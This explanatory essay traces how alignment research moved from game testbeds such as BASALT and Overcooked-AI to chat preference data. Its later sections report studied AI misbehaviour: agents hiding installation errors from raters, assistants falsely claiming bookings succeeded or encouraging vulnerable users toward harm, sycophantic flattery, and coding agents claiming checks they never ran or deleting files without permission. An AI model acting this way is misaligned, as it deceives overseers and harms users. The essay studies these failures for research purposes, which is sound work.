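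*BEDD* set rules for future tests: agents may see only the screen image, researchers may not modify the game, and people must do the final judging. The paper also expressed hope that others would train models on the dataset's comparisons to predict judges' preferences. Such a model could give quick feedback during development, which participants in 2021 had badly needed.

The organisers originally wanted to hold the contest every year, with harder tasks as agents improved, and eventually to see agents that could infer what people were building and help them. There appears to have been no third contest, and the organisers don't explain why in their papers. They also didn't plan to add more data to *BEDD*. Researchers seem to have made little use of it, since the University of Bath's research portal lists three citations for the *BEDD* paper, though such counts can miss some.

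### How newer agents do

Ryu and colleagues returned to the tasks in October 2026 with a system called Mirror. A large video model predicts what a skilled player's screen would show over the next second or two, and a smaller model works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. The smaller model starts with no training on the controls and learns by trying to follow the predicted video and training on what actually happens.

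For BASALT, the researchers fine-tuned the video model on recordings of people doing each task. Mirror therefore learns the goal from demonstrations, without a reward function or preference comparisons. The main version doesn't use the players' keystrokes either. The smaller model practised for only five hours of game time.

Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with the 2022 agents and with four newer models that take instructions in words and output game controls. The table gives success rates, with the best of these four models for each task:

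| Task | Mirror | Mirror trained with keystrokes | Best instruction-following model | GoUp (2022) | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 45% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror comes close to human players at finding caves and is, as far as its creators know, the first agent to make waterfalls through learned behaviour alone. But each agent played in only 11 worlds, and the two versions of Mirror differ by just one world on each of these tasks. No agent that relied on learning alone built a pen or a house. The comparison left out the strongest general-purpose AI models, so these failures don't show that the building tasks are beyond current AI.

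These success rates also don't measure the part of BASALT that was hard to specify. Ryu and colleagues replaced the human judges with objective criteria, which they considered fairer. A waterfall counted as a success if the agent had poured its water and was facing the waterfall at the end, whether or not the view was beautiful. This departs from the rule in *BEDD* that people should do the final judging.

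GoUp's results show how much this can matter. Ryu and colleagues took its games from the recordings in *BEDD*, and by their criteria it succeeded at building a house 91 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for people. The judges in 2022 saw a much larger difference, scoring its houses 1.11, compared with 2.28 and 2.34 for the two human players. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but an agent can evidently pass an objective test for building a house and still build one that judges consider much worse than a person's.

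Other recent work on Minecraft avoids the problem by choosing goals that are easy to check. *MineEvolve* (2026), for example, tests language-model agents on 70 tasks from the game's technology tree, in which players need simple tools and materials to obtain more advanced ones. With GPT-5.5, its agent succeeded about 77 percent of the time on the easier tasks, which involve wood, stone and gold. A program can score such tasks by checking the player's inventory, a method BASALT's organisers had tried to rule out.

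## Why did chat preference data take the place of these testbeds?

Alignment researchers moved to text mainly because pretrained language models could attempt the tasks people want help with, and they said so at the time. There is less evidence that they left the testbeds because the data was expensive or the methods failed. Customers and revenue probably explain the later growth of chat-based research better than they explain how it began. The change was also only a partial break, since researchers had already tested learning from preference comparisons in games, and some still build assistance testbeds.

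### From backflips to conversations

Christiano and colleagues developed their method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. With 700 human comparisons for each of eight robot tasks, their agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which would be hard to capture in a reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

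The comparisons had to continue as the agent improved. When they all came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations. Its agents, trained without the games' scores, beat an agent trained only by imitation in seven of nine games and played better than humans in two. The researchers also observed reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score from the reward model without doing what people wanted.

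*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. In one task, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and paid labellers picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

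Summarising was harder. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news. Ziegler and colleagues did not consider this a success, because they suspected that labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying the first three sentences of each article did even better with the same labellers.

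Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their labellers. The researchers gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked their choices throughout the project. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The project produced 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. A bigger model trained on the comparisons did even better, and kept most of its advantage when the researchers corrected for length. But when they optimized too strongly against an early reward model, the summaries got worse.

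*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, proposed studying an assistant that could help with any task involving text and was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Much of the paper compares ways of learning from existing data, including the summary comparisons. Models trained to recognise the better of two answers did much better than models trained to imitate good ones when answers could be ranked from worse to better, but there was little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong. Some of these tests used only 500 pairs of answers.

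In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total. Labellers preferred replies from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts were chat, and nearly half asked the model to write something, such as a short story, so "chat data" is a slightly loose name.

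*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) came soon after *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and focused on conversation. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies. Some chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and judged the replies by how harmful they were. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. A model trained only on the helpfulness data was far easier to provoke into harmful replies than one trained on both kinds. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used feedback from an AI for harmlessness.

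### The case for working with real models

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the case for this kind of research in 2021. She proposed that researchers practise on models that could already outdo some people at a task, and her main example was getting health advice from GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a vast amount of text, including a lot about illness, so it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. Researchers would have to get the best advice the model could give, even when the people judging that advice knew less about medicine.

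Cotra was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, which have no exact training signal. Go is not a fuzzy task, because a program can always determine the winner. The BASALT tasks are fuzzy, but the agents attempting them were so much worse than people that a judge could easily spot the failures. In her view, supervising a model that might have more knowledge than its judges was closer to the problem researchers would eventually face.

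She compared her proposal with three existing kinds of alignment research, including work on games and gridworlds. She mainly argued that people generally get good at something by practising the nearest thing to it. If researchers worked on real models early, they might also discover serious problems while the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. The field could grow faster too, because the work needed software engineers and people who could manage contractors, who are easier to find than people with a talent for abstract theory.

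According to Cotra, researchers had no access to models that could outdo people at fuzzy tasks until about 2019, and had mostly formed their research plans before then. She considered the summarising work of Stiennon and colleagues the closest existing example of work with such models, though their model had surpassed only the people who wrote summaries, not those who judged them.

One commenter replied that any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was doomed, because training would reward answers that looked good, whether or not they were. The same pressure would produce impressive demonstrations and attract investors, so these failures could easily be mistaken for progress.

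Cotra's proposal included a partial answer, which she called sandwiching. People who know less about a subject than the model supervise its training, and experts check whether the result matches their own judgement. The test is valid only if the experts stay out of the training entirely. The commenter thought this was the most promising part of the proposal, but gave an 80 percent chance that nobody could make it work across subjects without a major conceptual advance. The commenter pointed out that business owners have relied on lawyers to draft contracts for centuries, yet an owner who knows the law still gets a better contract.

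Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were more concerned that nobody knew what was happening inside GPT-3. Yudkowsky wanted methods for finding the model's medical knowledge and getting it to use that knowledge, rather than more pressure from outside. He also asked how people could safely use a system that was better at finding persuasive answers than they were at noticing when they had been fooled. Hubinger expected much of the effort to go into making a useful product, which would teach researchers little about alignment. Cotra answered that usefulness was only a sign that the researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and Hubinger was more persuaded by the end of the exchange.

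Both approved of the summarising work, and neither was arguing for a return to games. Yudkowsky wrote that he would look for other funders if a proposal that good were going unfunded. Another commenter defended small artificial models of a problem, and complained that Cotra had barely argued for why work at scale would be more valuable. The complaint seems fair, because although working on real systems is a good way to find problems, it can be a poor way to isolate their causes.

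### What pretraining added

The best-documented explanation, at least for the move to text, is that language models already contained knowledge about human goals that game agents lacked. Ziegler and colleagues observed that most reward learning had used simulated environments, although people often express complicated information about their values in language. They thought that reward learning for language was key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world. Askell and colleagues wrote that researchers had a good excuse for not working on general assistants until large language models arrived, because no general and highly capable system had existed to study.

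Their prompting experiments support the idea that pretraining supplied some of this knowledge. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before each new request. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour, presumably because their training text contained plenty of evidence about how such an assistant would act. The prompt also helped larger models more than smaller ones.

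The style task supports the same conclusion. Ziegler and colleagues found no clear improvement when they used 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000, and they cited earlier evidence that a pretrained model can learn to recognise positive writing from very few examples. GPT-2 had probably already learned what cheerful prose was, so the labellers only had to show that they wanted it.

However, agents without pretraining could also learn from very little feedback. Christiano's robots needed only 700 comparisons to learn to run or hop. So pretraining doesn't seem to have been necessary to keep the number of comparisons low. It probably mattered more because it widened the range of things people could ask for. A robot that had learned to hop couldn't interpret a word like "village", whereas a language model could try to follow an instruction that none of its labellers had seen. Ouyang and colleagues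 found that their model sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although these were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

The second BASALT contest is a rough check on this explanation. Its participants started from VPT, which was also heavily pretrained, but on Minecraft videos, and preference data still didn't visibly improve it. Perhaps watching people play teaches an agent how they move but not what "in the style of the village" means. This is an inference, and the contest provided too little preference data to test it properly.

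### The price of a comparison

Cost is another possible explanation. Comparing two texts costs less than comparing two Minecraft videos, but more than comparing two Atari clips. Contractors in Christiano's Atari experiments took three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36, not much more than the $25 of computing needed to train the agent. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Even if that means only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes. Each BASALT comparison took about five minutes and cost the organisers almost $5.

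Reading is slow, so researchers looked for ways to use labellers' time efficiently. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four continuations at once so that they read the opening passage only once, and Ouyang's team later had labellers rank up to nine replies. Askell and colleagues warned that high-quality human feedback could be expensive, and tried training reward models first on public data such as votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

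Another advantage of comparisons is that nobody has to predict what a person will do next. Carroll and colleagues had to build imitation players for Overcooked-AI, and some of these were poor. The problem is worse in an assistance game because the person's next move depends on what the assistant just did, so recordings made with one assistant may be a bad guide to how people would behave with another.

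A reward model can instead stand in for the labellers between rounds of feedback. Ziegler and colleagues used no more than 60,000 labels for a run of two million training episodes. They first collected labels continuously while the model trained, but this complicated the software and made it hard to catch bad labellers in time. They recommended alternating between collecting a large batch of labels and training on it, as Stiennon's team then did. It's hard to see how an assistant could learn to work alongside someone this way unless a program played the person's part between batches.

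Researchers who use comparisons still need to know something about the people making them, as the copied summaries showed. The labellers were consistent enough for a model to learn from their choices, but they rewarded copying, which the researchers hadn't intended. Correcting this took detailed instructions and a lot of the researchers' own time.

Christiano and colleagues cited the low cost of feedback as a reason to use comparisons, but only for games and robots. None of the papers on text cites it as a reason for leaving the testbeds, so that part of the explanation is an inference. It also reverses the relative costs for Atari.

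### Were assistance games too hard to solve?

Researchers could solve assistance games exactly only for very small problems, so they had reason to look elsewhere. Shah recalled that most had dropped the second player before Overcooked-AI because deep reinforcement learning handled the full game badly. This helps explain why preference learning was already a separate subject by 2019.

The difficulty of solving assistance games does not explain why text then overtook Overcooked-AI and BASALT, since neither requires solving one. Researchers were also not avoiding computationally demanding methods in general. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 days of graphics-processor time to train their larger model with reinforcement learning, and they seem to have been willing to use that much computing when they expected a useful result.

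Shah later gave a different reason for working less on assistance games. He divided alignment into two questions, what an AI system should do and how to make it do that, and he thought the second was more pressing. Assistance games are an answer to the first question, because they describe a system that acts as an assistant instead of pursuing a fixed goal of its own. Deep learning is an answer to the second, so the two approaches are compatible, and *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* had already combined them.

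Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disagreed that the two fit together. He thought, with moderate confidence, that assistance games were mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. The disagreement seems to be about whether a good account of what an assistant should do is useful before anyone can reliably train a system to do it. Shah's reason is documented, but it is only one researcher's, and it concerns priorities more than the cost of computing.

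### Why BASALT can't have caused the move

Preference learning didn't visibly help agents in the second BASALT contest, but it had already produced large improvements in summaries and in replies to instructions. Researchers can't have chosen text by comparing these results, because the text results came first. Stiennon and colleagues published their summarising results before the first BASALT contest in 2021, and Ouyang's paper came out months before the second. The organisers of the second contest were trying to encourage the same kind of fine-tuning in Minecraft.

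The contest was also a poor comparison of text with games. It allowed about as much computing per task as each of Christiano's Atari agents had used, about a day on one K80 graphics card, although VPT was a much bigger network to train. But at the judges' pace, the contest's ten hours of feedback would give about 30 comparisons per task, compared with 5,500 for each Atari game.

A team could have used clips of a second or two, as Christiano did. At three to five seconds per answer, ten hours would then give roughly 1,800 to 3,000 comparisons per task. But a two-second clip of someone placing a block gives very little indication of whether the finished house will suit the village. In Atari, a short clip often shows whether the agent is doing well. A summary has a similar advantage, since the labeller can read all of it before choosing.

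Preference learning may therefore work best when people can see the whole result quickly, whether it is text or a backflip. None of the early text researchers seems to have cited failures in Minecraft as a reason for the change. BASALT's results may later have discouraged people from returning to games, but that is a guess.

### Customers and revenue

Commercial use directly affected the research. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models through a web interface, which warned them that OpenAI might use their data for training. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, and they tested the model on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

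These customers gave the researchers a large supply of requests from people who wanted the answers, which no testbed had. Labellers strongly preferred the new model to versions of GPT-3 trained on public collections of language tasks, partly because those collections contain a lot of classification and question answering, while customers more often wanted help with writing or ideas.

Revenue is harder to link to the start of the change. In the 2021 discussion, Cotra doubted that profit was the main motive for human-feedback research, because it didn't yet seem very profitable. She believed that people worried about the long-term risks of AI had spent much more time and money on older kinds of alignment research than on human feedback. She also credited Paul Christiano's concern about those risks for the summarising project, which wasn't a product, and guessed that without him nothing comparable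 would have appeared for another year or so.

Revenue probably mattered more once companies were selling chat assistants, because they then had a commercial reason to pay for preference data and for people who knew how to use it. This is an inference about the field's later growth, whereas the use of customers' prompts is documented in the research.

### Was it really a replacement?

Many of the researchers who had worked with simulated environments also worked on text, where they applied a method they already had. Paul Christiano co-wrote the paper on the 2017 experiments and OpenAI's 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers on text. Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's account of the boat that went round in circles, the Atari papers, both summarising papers and the proposal for a language assistant.

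Shah goes further and sees reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as partly a success for the group behind assistance games. That group was based mainly at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL. Russell had argued that AI researchers needed to stop giving systems fixed, hand-written goals. RLHF did change this, and Shah says the center did a lot of the early work on it. He also notes that products such as ChatGPT and Claude look very much like assistants, as Russell's group had hoped AI systems would.

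The record supports only a weaker version of the claim that chat preference data replaced these testbeds. The main papers from 2017 to 2022 on learning from human preferences came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Christiano's team noted that their method resembled cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), but that doesn't show that CIRL led them to it. Rohin Shah, who did his PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thinks the centre's work on CIRL probably had little effect on the design of chat assistants.

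Preference comparisons and assistance games partly grew out of the same researchers' work, well before either had anything to do with chat. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their way of asking for feedback closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, in which an agent learns from preferences between pairs of its attempts. Fern and Tadepalli had introduced the hidden-goal MDP two years earlier.

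Alignment researchers changed where they spent their time. In a later online discussion about benchmarks for learning human values, one participant said that most researchers on the subject had moved from video games to language models as the models became more capable. The participant also thought that few people were still interested in learning values from demonstrations. That matches the careers described here, but it is one person's impression. A count of papers by year would be better evidence of the size of the shift.

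### Where the testbeds went

Outside alignment research, Overcooked-AI became a standard benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, or cooperation with unfamiliar partners. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2026) still list it and the card game Hanabi among the most popular benchmarks for this problem. They argue that neither is realistic enough for robots that care for people, and instead offer five simulated tasks in which a robot arm scratches an itch, brushes teeth, feeds someone with a spoon, washes the arm of someone in bed, or lifts a weak arm into a new position.

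The patient is a simulated humanoid that can help, for instance by moving its mouth towards the spoon. It may have a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. It can also have preferences about how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves and how often it breaks and renews contact. These preferences make up 40 to 50 percent of the reward available at each step, so a robot that handles the patient roughly can't score well.

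As in Fictitious Co-Play, the robot trains with a varied pool of partners. Hinckeldey and colleagues created 630 humanoids for each task, trained the robot with some of them and tested it with others. The robot did worse with partners whose combinations of preferences were new to it, though much of the gap closed when the training partners resembled the test partners. The simulation runs up to 412 times as fast as an older one for similar tasks, so researchers can try many more partners.

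The patients are all programs. The shared reward and varied partners make the tasks look a lot like assistance games, and the robot does have to adapt to how each patient moves. But when a patient has preferences, the researchers include them in what the robot observes, so the robot never has to infer them.

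## What did the testbeds measure that chat evaluations do not?

The older testbeds measured how a person's task turned out, including how much of the work the person still had to do and how well an agent worked with a partner it had never met. A standard chat evaluation records which reply somebody preferred or how a judge graded it. People sometimes prefer a reply that doesn't help them, and an assistant trained on their approval can learn to produce more of those replies. But chat evaluations cover a far wider range of requests than the testbeds did, and the testbeds could measure success precisely only because their designers had defined it.

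### How people score chat models now

The company Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by pairwise votes. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for the better one, and only then learns which models wrote them. Votes don't count towards the public ranking if the visitor chose the models by name. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. It shares some of this feedback with developers, so votes can influence how models are built as well as how they rank.

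A language model can replace human voters as the judge. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, in categories such as honesty and corrigibility. An AI judge scored the results, and the researchers checked its scores against human judges. Such checks matter because Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than people do. Arena now publishes automatic ratings for models that don't yet have enough human votes.

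An evaluation can also grade each reply separately. BullshitBench, which Arena described in March 2026, tests whether a model challenges the nonsensical premise of a question or answers as if it made sense. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2 to 91 percent across more than 80 models.

The preference data used for training is similarly narrow. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the two conversations raters compare for RLHF differ only in the assistant's last message. The rater doesn't see where either message would have led.

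The table compares these methods with six things the testbeds measured or allowed researchers to study.

| Quantity | How a testbed measured it | What a chat score usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the person's true goal | Researchers compare the result with the hidden goal, θ | Which reply a user or judge preferred |
| Goals inferred from actions | A gridworld robot watches a person act, then acts alone | How well a reply fits a written request |
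| Human effort saved | Researchers count the person's actions with and without help | Nothing about the user's work |
| Whether to ask, wait or act | A small assistance game values each choice by the final reward | How good the first reply looks |
| Performance with unfamiliar partners | An Overcooked-AI agent plays with people or models kept out of its training | An average over many users |
| Adjustment to a partner during the task | Researchers score and watch whole games of Overcooked-AI | Usually the quality of one reply |

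### A good rating can hide a failure

In an assistance game, the researcher knows the person's goal, θ, and can check the result against it, whereas a chat vote records only the person's opinion. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much of a building each pair completed and separately asked participants how helpful the assistant had been. The two measures would have disagreed if participants had rated an assistant as helpful when it built the wrong thing.

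That would matter less if people could see everything the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when they can't. In one example, an AI agent is installing graphics software and a rater sees only the log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message, but the agent can suppress it. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

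Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rater values a visible failure at −2, a hidden failure at −3 and no attempt at 0. A rater who thinks silence is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt will value it at −1.5, and so prefer it to an error message. The rater would prefer the error message only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hides error messages, so an agent trained on this rater's choices learns to hide them.

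Lang and colleagues showed that this is part of a more general problem. Let J(π) be the true value that a policy π earns on average, and J_obs(π) the value it appears to earn, given what the rater sees and believes. With enough comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The two values are related by

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's results and E⁻ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates them.

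If the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the policy that is truly best, the other two terms must account for the difference, so it has a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call a larger E⁺ deceptive inflation, and hiding the error is an example. They call a smaller E⁻ overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

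The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

Taking the rater's limited view into account produced the best policy in three of the four small simulated cases that Lang and colleagues tried, although they attributed one of the three to luck. But even unlimited ratings can leave the goal uncertain. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of how much the rater values the two outcomes. These experiments used a synthetic rater and a few possible actions, so we can't infer from them how large the problem is in real chat systems.

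### Training on users' approval

Micah Carroll, who led the first Overcooked-AI experiments, later helped lead the study *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). He and his colleagues took a small language model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

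In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to respond badly when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

In another setting, users told the assistant about a harmful temptation such as drug use. The researchers made only 2 percent of these users likely to reward encouragement, and described those users as gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In further tests, it could also learn this without being told that the users were gullible.

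Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often failed to detect the change. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored about the same on these tests as the original model. This may be because test prompts lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Attempts to prevent the problem sometimes made it harder to detect. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75 percent of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the assistant's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to nudge people away from booking instead. Language models used as judges could recognise openly harmful replies but sometimes missed subtler ones like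 these.

All the users in this study were programs, and the researchers wrote the bad preferences into them. The results are good evidence that training can find and exploit such users, but not evidence of how common they are. Paid raters are also harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate it. However, Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding answers.

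OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

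OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its launch process and decided to go ahead. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

In its first statement, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Any score based on a single reply risks missing those changes.

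This episode is strong evidence that users can approve of a model its developer considers worse. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the problem, since OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information.

Developers can also train a model specifically to win votes. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena changed its leaderboard policies as a result.

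### Checking what the assistant claims

Some newer evaluations check whether an assistant's statements are accurate as well as whether people liked them. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. To produce it, Arena labelled over two million claims from about 170,000 pairwise comparisons. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if it is true according to verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. At launch, Arena still ranked by preference alone unless visitors switched on the adjustment, which gave accuracy 25 percent of the weight by default. Accuracy is only part of success, because an accurate answer to the wrong question doesn't help the person who asked.

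AI agents that run commands leave a log, which makes their claims easier to check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how to compare a coding assistant's account of its work with the log. The assistant might say that a program works without having tested it, or leave an error out of its summary. Leaving out an error closely resembles Lang and colleagues' installation example.

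Arena found that when agents fall short on a job with several parts, they usually leave one part incomplete. More rarely, they present incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls bluffing. In October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. It reported that alignment was improving between model generations, but that even leading models still claimed to have run checks they had not run and deleted files without permission.

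So current models fail in these ways with real users. To measure how far ratings differ from success, researchers would also need to know how often users approved of the sessions with these failures.

### What people show and how much they still have to do

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' gridworld, the robot learned the goal from a person's actions, and the reward it later missed measured how well it had understood the person.

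In a chat evaluation, the user writes a request and somebody judges the reply. The assistant may still have to infer much of the user's goal from a short request, but people can often show through their actions what would be tedious to describe. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, a player outlines the foundation of a house, and the assistant recognises it and digs it out.

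Arena collects evidence from users' actions when they work with agents, such as whether they download a file the agent made. These actions measure how well the agent did after the work is finished. They don't test whether the agent could have worked out the goal by watching the user.

Researchers can also measure how much work an assistant saves. In their human study, Laidlaw and colleagues counted how many blocks each participant placed or broke with an assistant, then divided by the number the same participant needed alone. A result of 0.8 would mean the assistant saved a fifth of the work.

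This figure has to be read alongside how much of the task the pair completed, because a person can take fewer actions without getting any help. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions might stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

A vote doesn't record this kind of effort. Two replies could win equally often even if one takes a minute to use and the other takes an hour to correct. Arena's agent evaluation comes a little closer because it calculates the cost of each session. Some models with low prices are expensive per session, partly because users need more turns before they are satisfied. The session cost therefore includes the effect of the user's extra work, but doesn't separate it from the cost of extra steps by the agent.

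### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants can ask, wait, or act on its best guess. Assistance games score each choice by the reward the person and the assistant eventually earn together, which is why the pie-baking robot of Shah and colleagues made the dough before it knew which filling the person wanted.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone asks an assistant to clean up a spreadsheet. There is a 0.6 chance that they want the formatting tidied and a 0.4 chance that they want duplicate rows removed. A right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth −0.5 because the person has to undo it, and a question costs 0.1 for the interruption. The values are:

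- **Guess that they want the formatting tidied:** 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4
- **Ask first, then do the right job:** 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Asking is worth more than twice as much as guessing, and it would remain the better choice as long as the penalty for asking was less than 0.6. With a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should guess only if it is more than about 93 percent sure what the person wants. These figures hold if the person answers clearly and the assistant then does the job properly.

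A judge who sees only the first reply compares a tidied spreadsheet with a question. If the judge also assumes that the request was about formatting, the guess looks like a finished job and the question looks like a delay. Even a judge who knew all the probabilities would give the guess 0.4 and the question −0.1 if they counted only what had happened so far, because the benefit of asking comes in the next turn.

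Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training models to produce highly rated single replies discourages them from asking clarifying questions. The argument is reasonable, but raters don't have to prefer a guess. They can notice that a request is ambiguous and reward a model for asking. BullshitBench already tests a related ability, which is challenging a bad question instead of answering it. But a single-reply test can only do this well if somebody decides in advance when a direct answer would be wrong. An assistance game doesn't need that decision, because the final reward already includes the benefits and drawbacks of asking.

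Waiting is harder to test in a chat. The assistant normally replies as soon as the user sends a message and does nothing until the next one, so it cannot watch for a while before deciding whether to help.

### New partners and changes of plan

In Overcooked-AI, researchers could keep the kitchen the same and change only the partner. If an agent did badly with a beginner or with someone who wanted tomato soup, they knew the kitchen wasn't the reason. Chat evaluations also use unfamiliar partners, and many more of them, but on Arena the user and the request both change from one comparison to the next. A low chat score could mean that the request was difficult or that the model serves that kind of user badly.

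An average can also hide poor results for a small group. A model that satisfied a 2 percent minority of users only 20 percent of the time, and everyone else 95 percent of the time, would still average 93.5 percent. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly towards a group of that size. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges a milder form of the problem, saying that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default personality can't suit everyone's preferences. Averages were a problem in Overcooked-AI too, so Knott and colleagues wrote separate tests for different kinds of partner.

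The kitchen games also gave agents time to adjust, and Carroll and colleagues scored each game as a whole. Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game were impressed by how the assistant adjusted. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break the others.

A vote on one reply can't measure this, but Arena's agent evaluation partly does. At its launch in June 2026, one of its five measures was steerability. When a user corrects an agent during a task, Arena records whether the user accepts the agent's attempted fix. By November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed separate leaderboards for steering, alignment and task outcome.

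This matters in practice because people's instructions often change during a job. Arena found that most users begin by handing over a whole task. After seeing the first response, they take back control far more often than they give up more of it. But the steerability measure depends on the user's judgement, and a user might accept a fix that doesn't work.

Adjusting is also not always right. Arena found that when agents push back against users, they usually sound firm but give way under further pressure. Giving way in a narrow kitchen often lets both cooks get on with their work, but giving way in a conversation to someone who is wrong can be another form of sycophancy.

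### What the games left out

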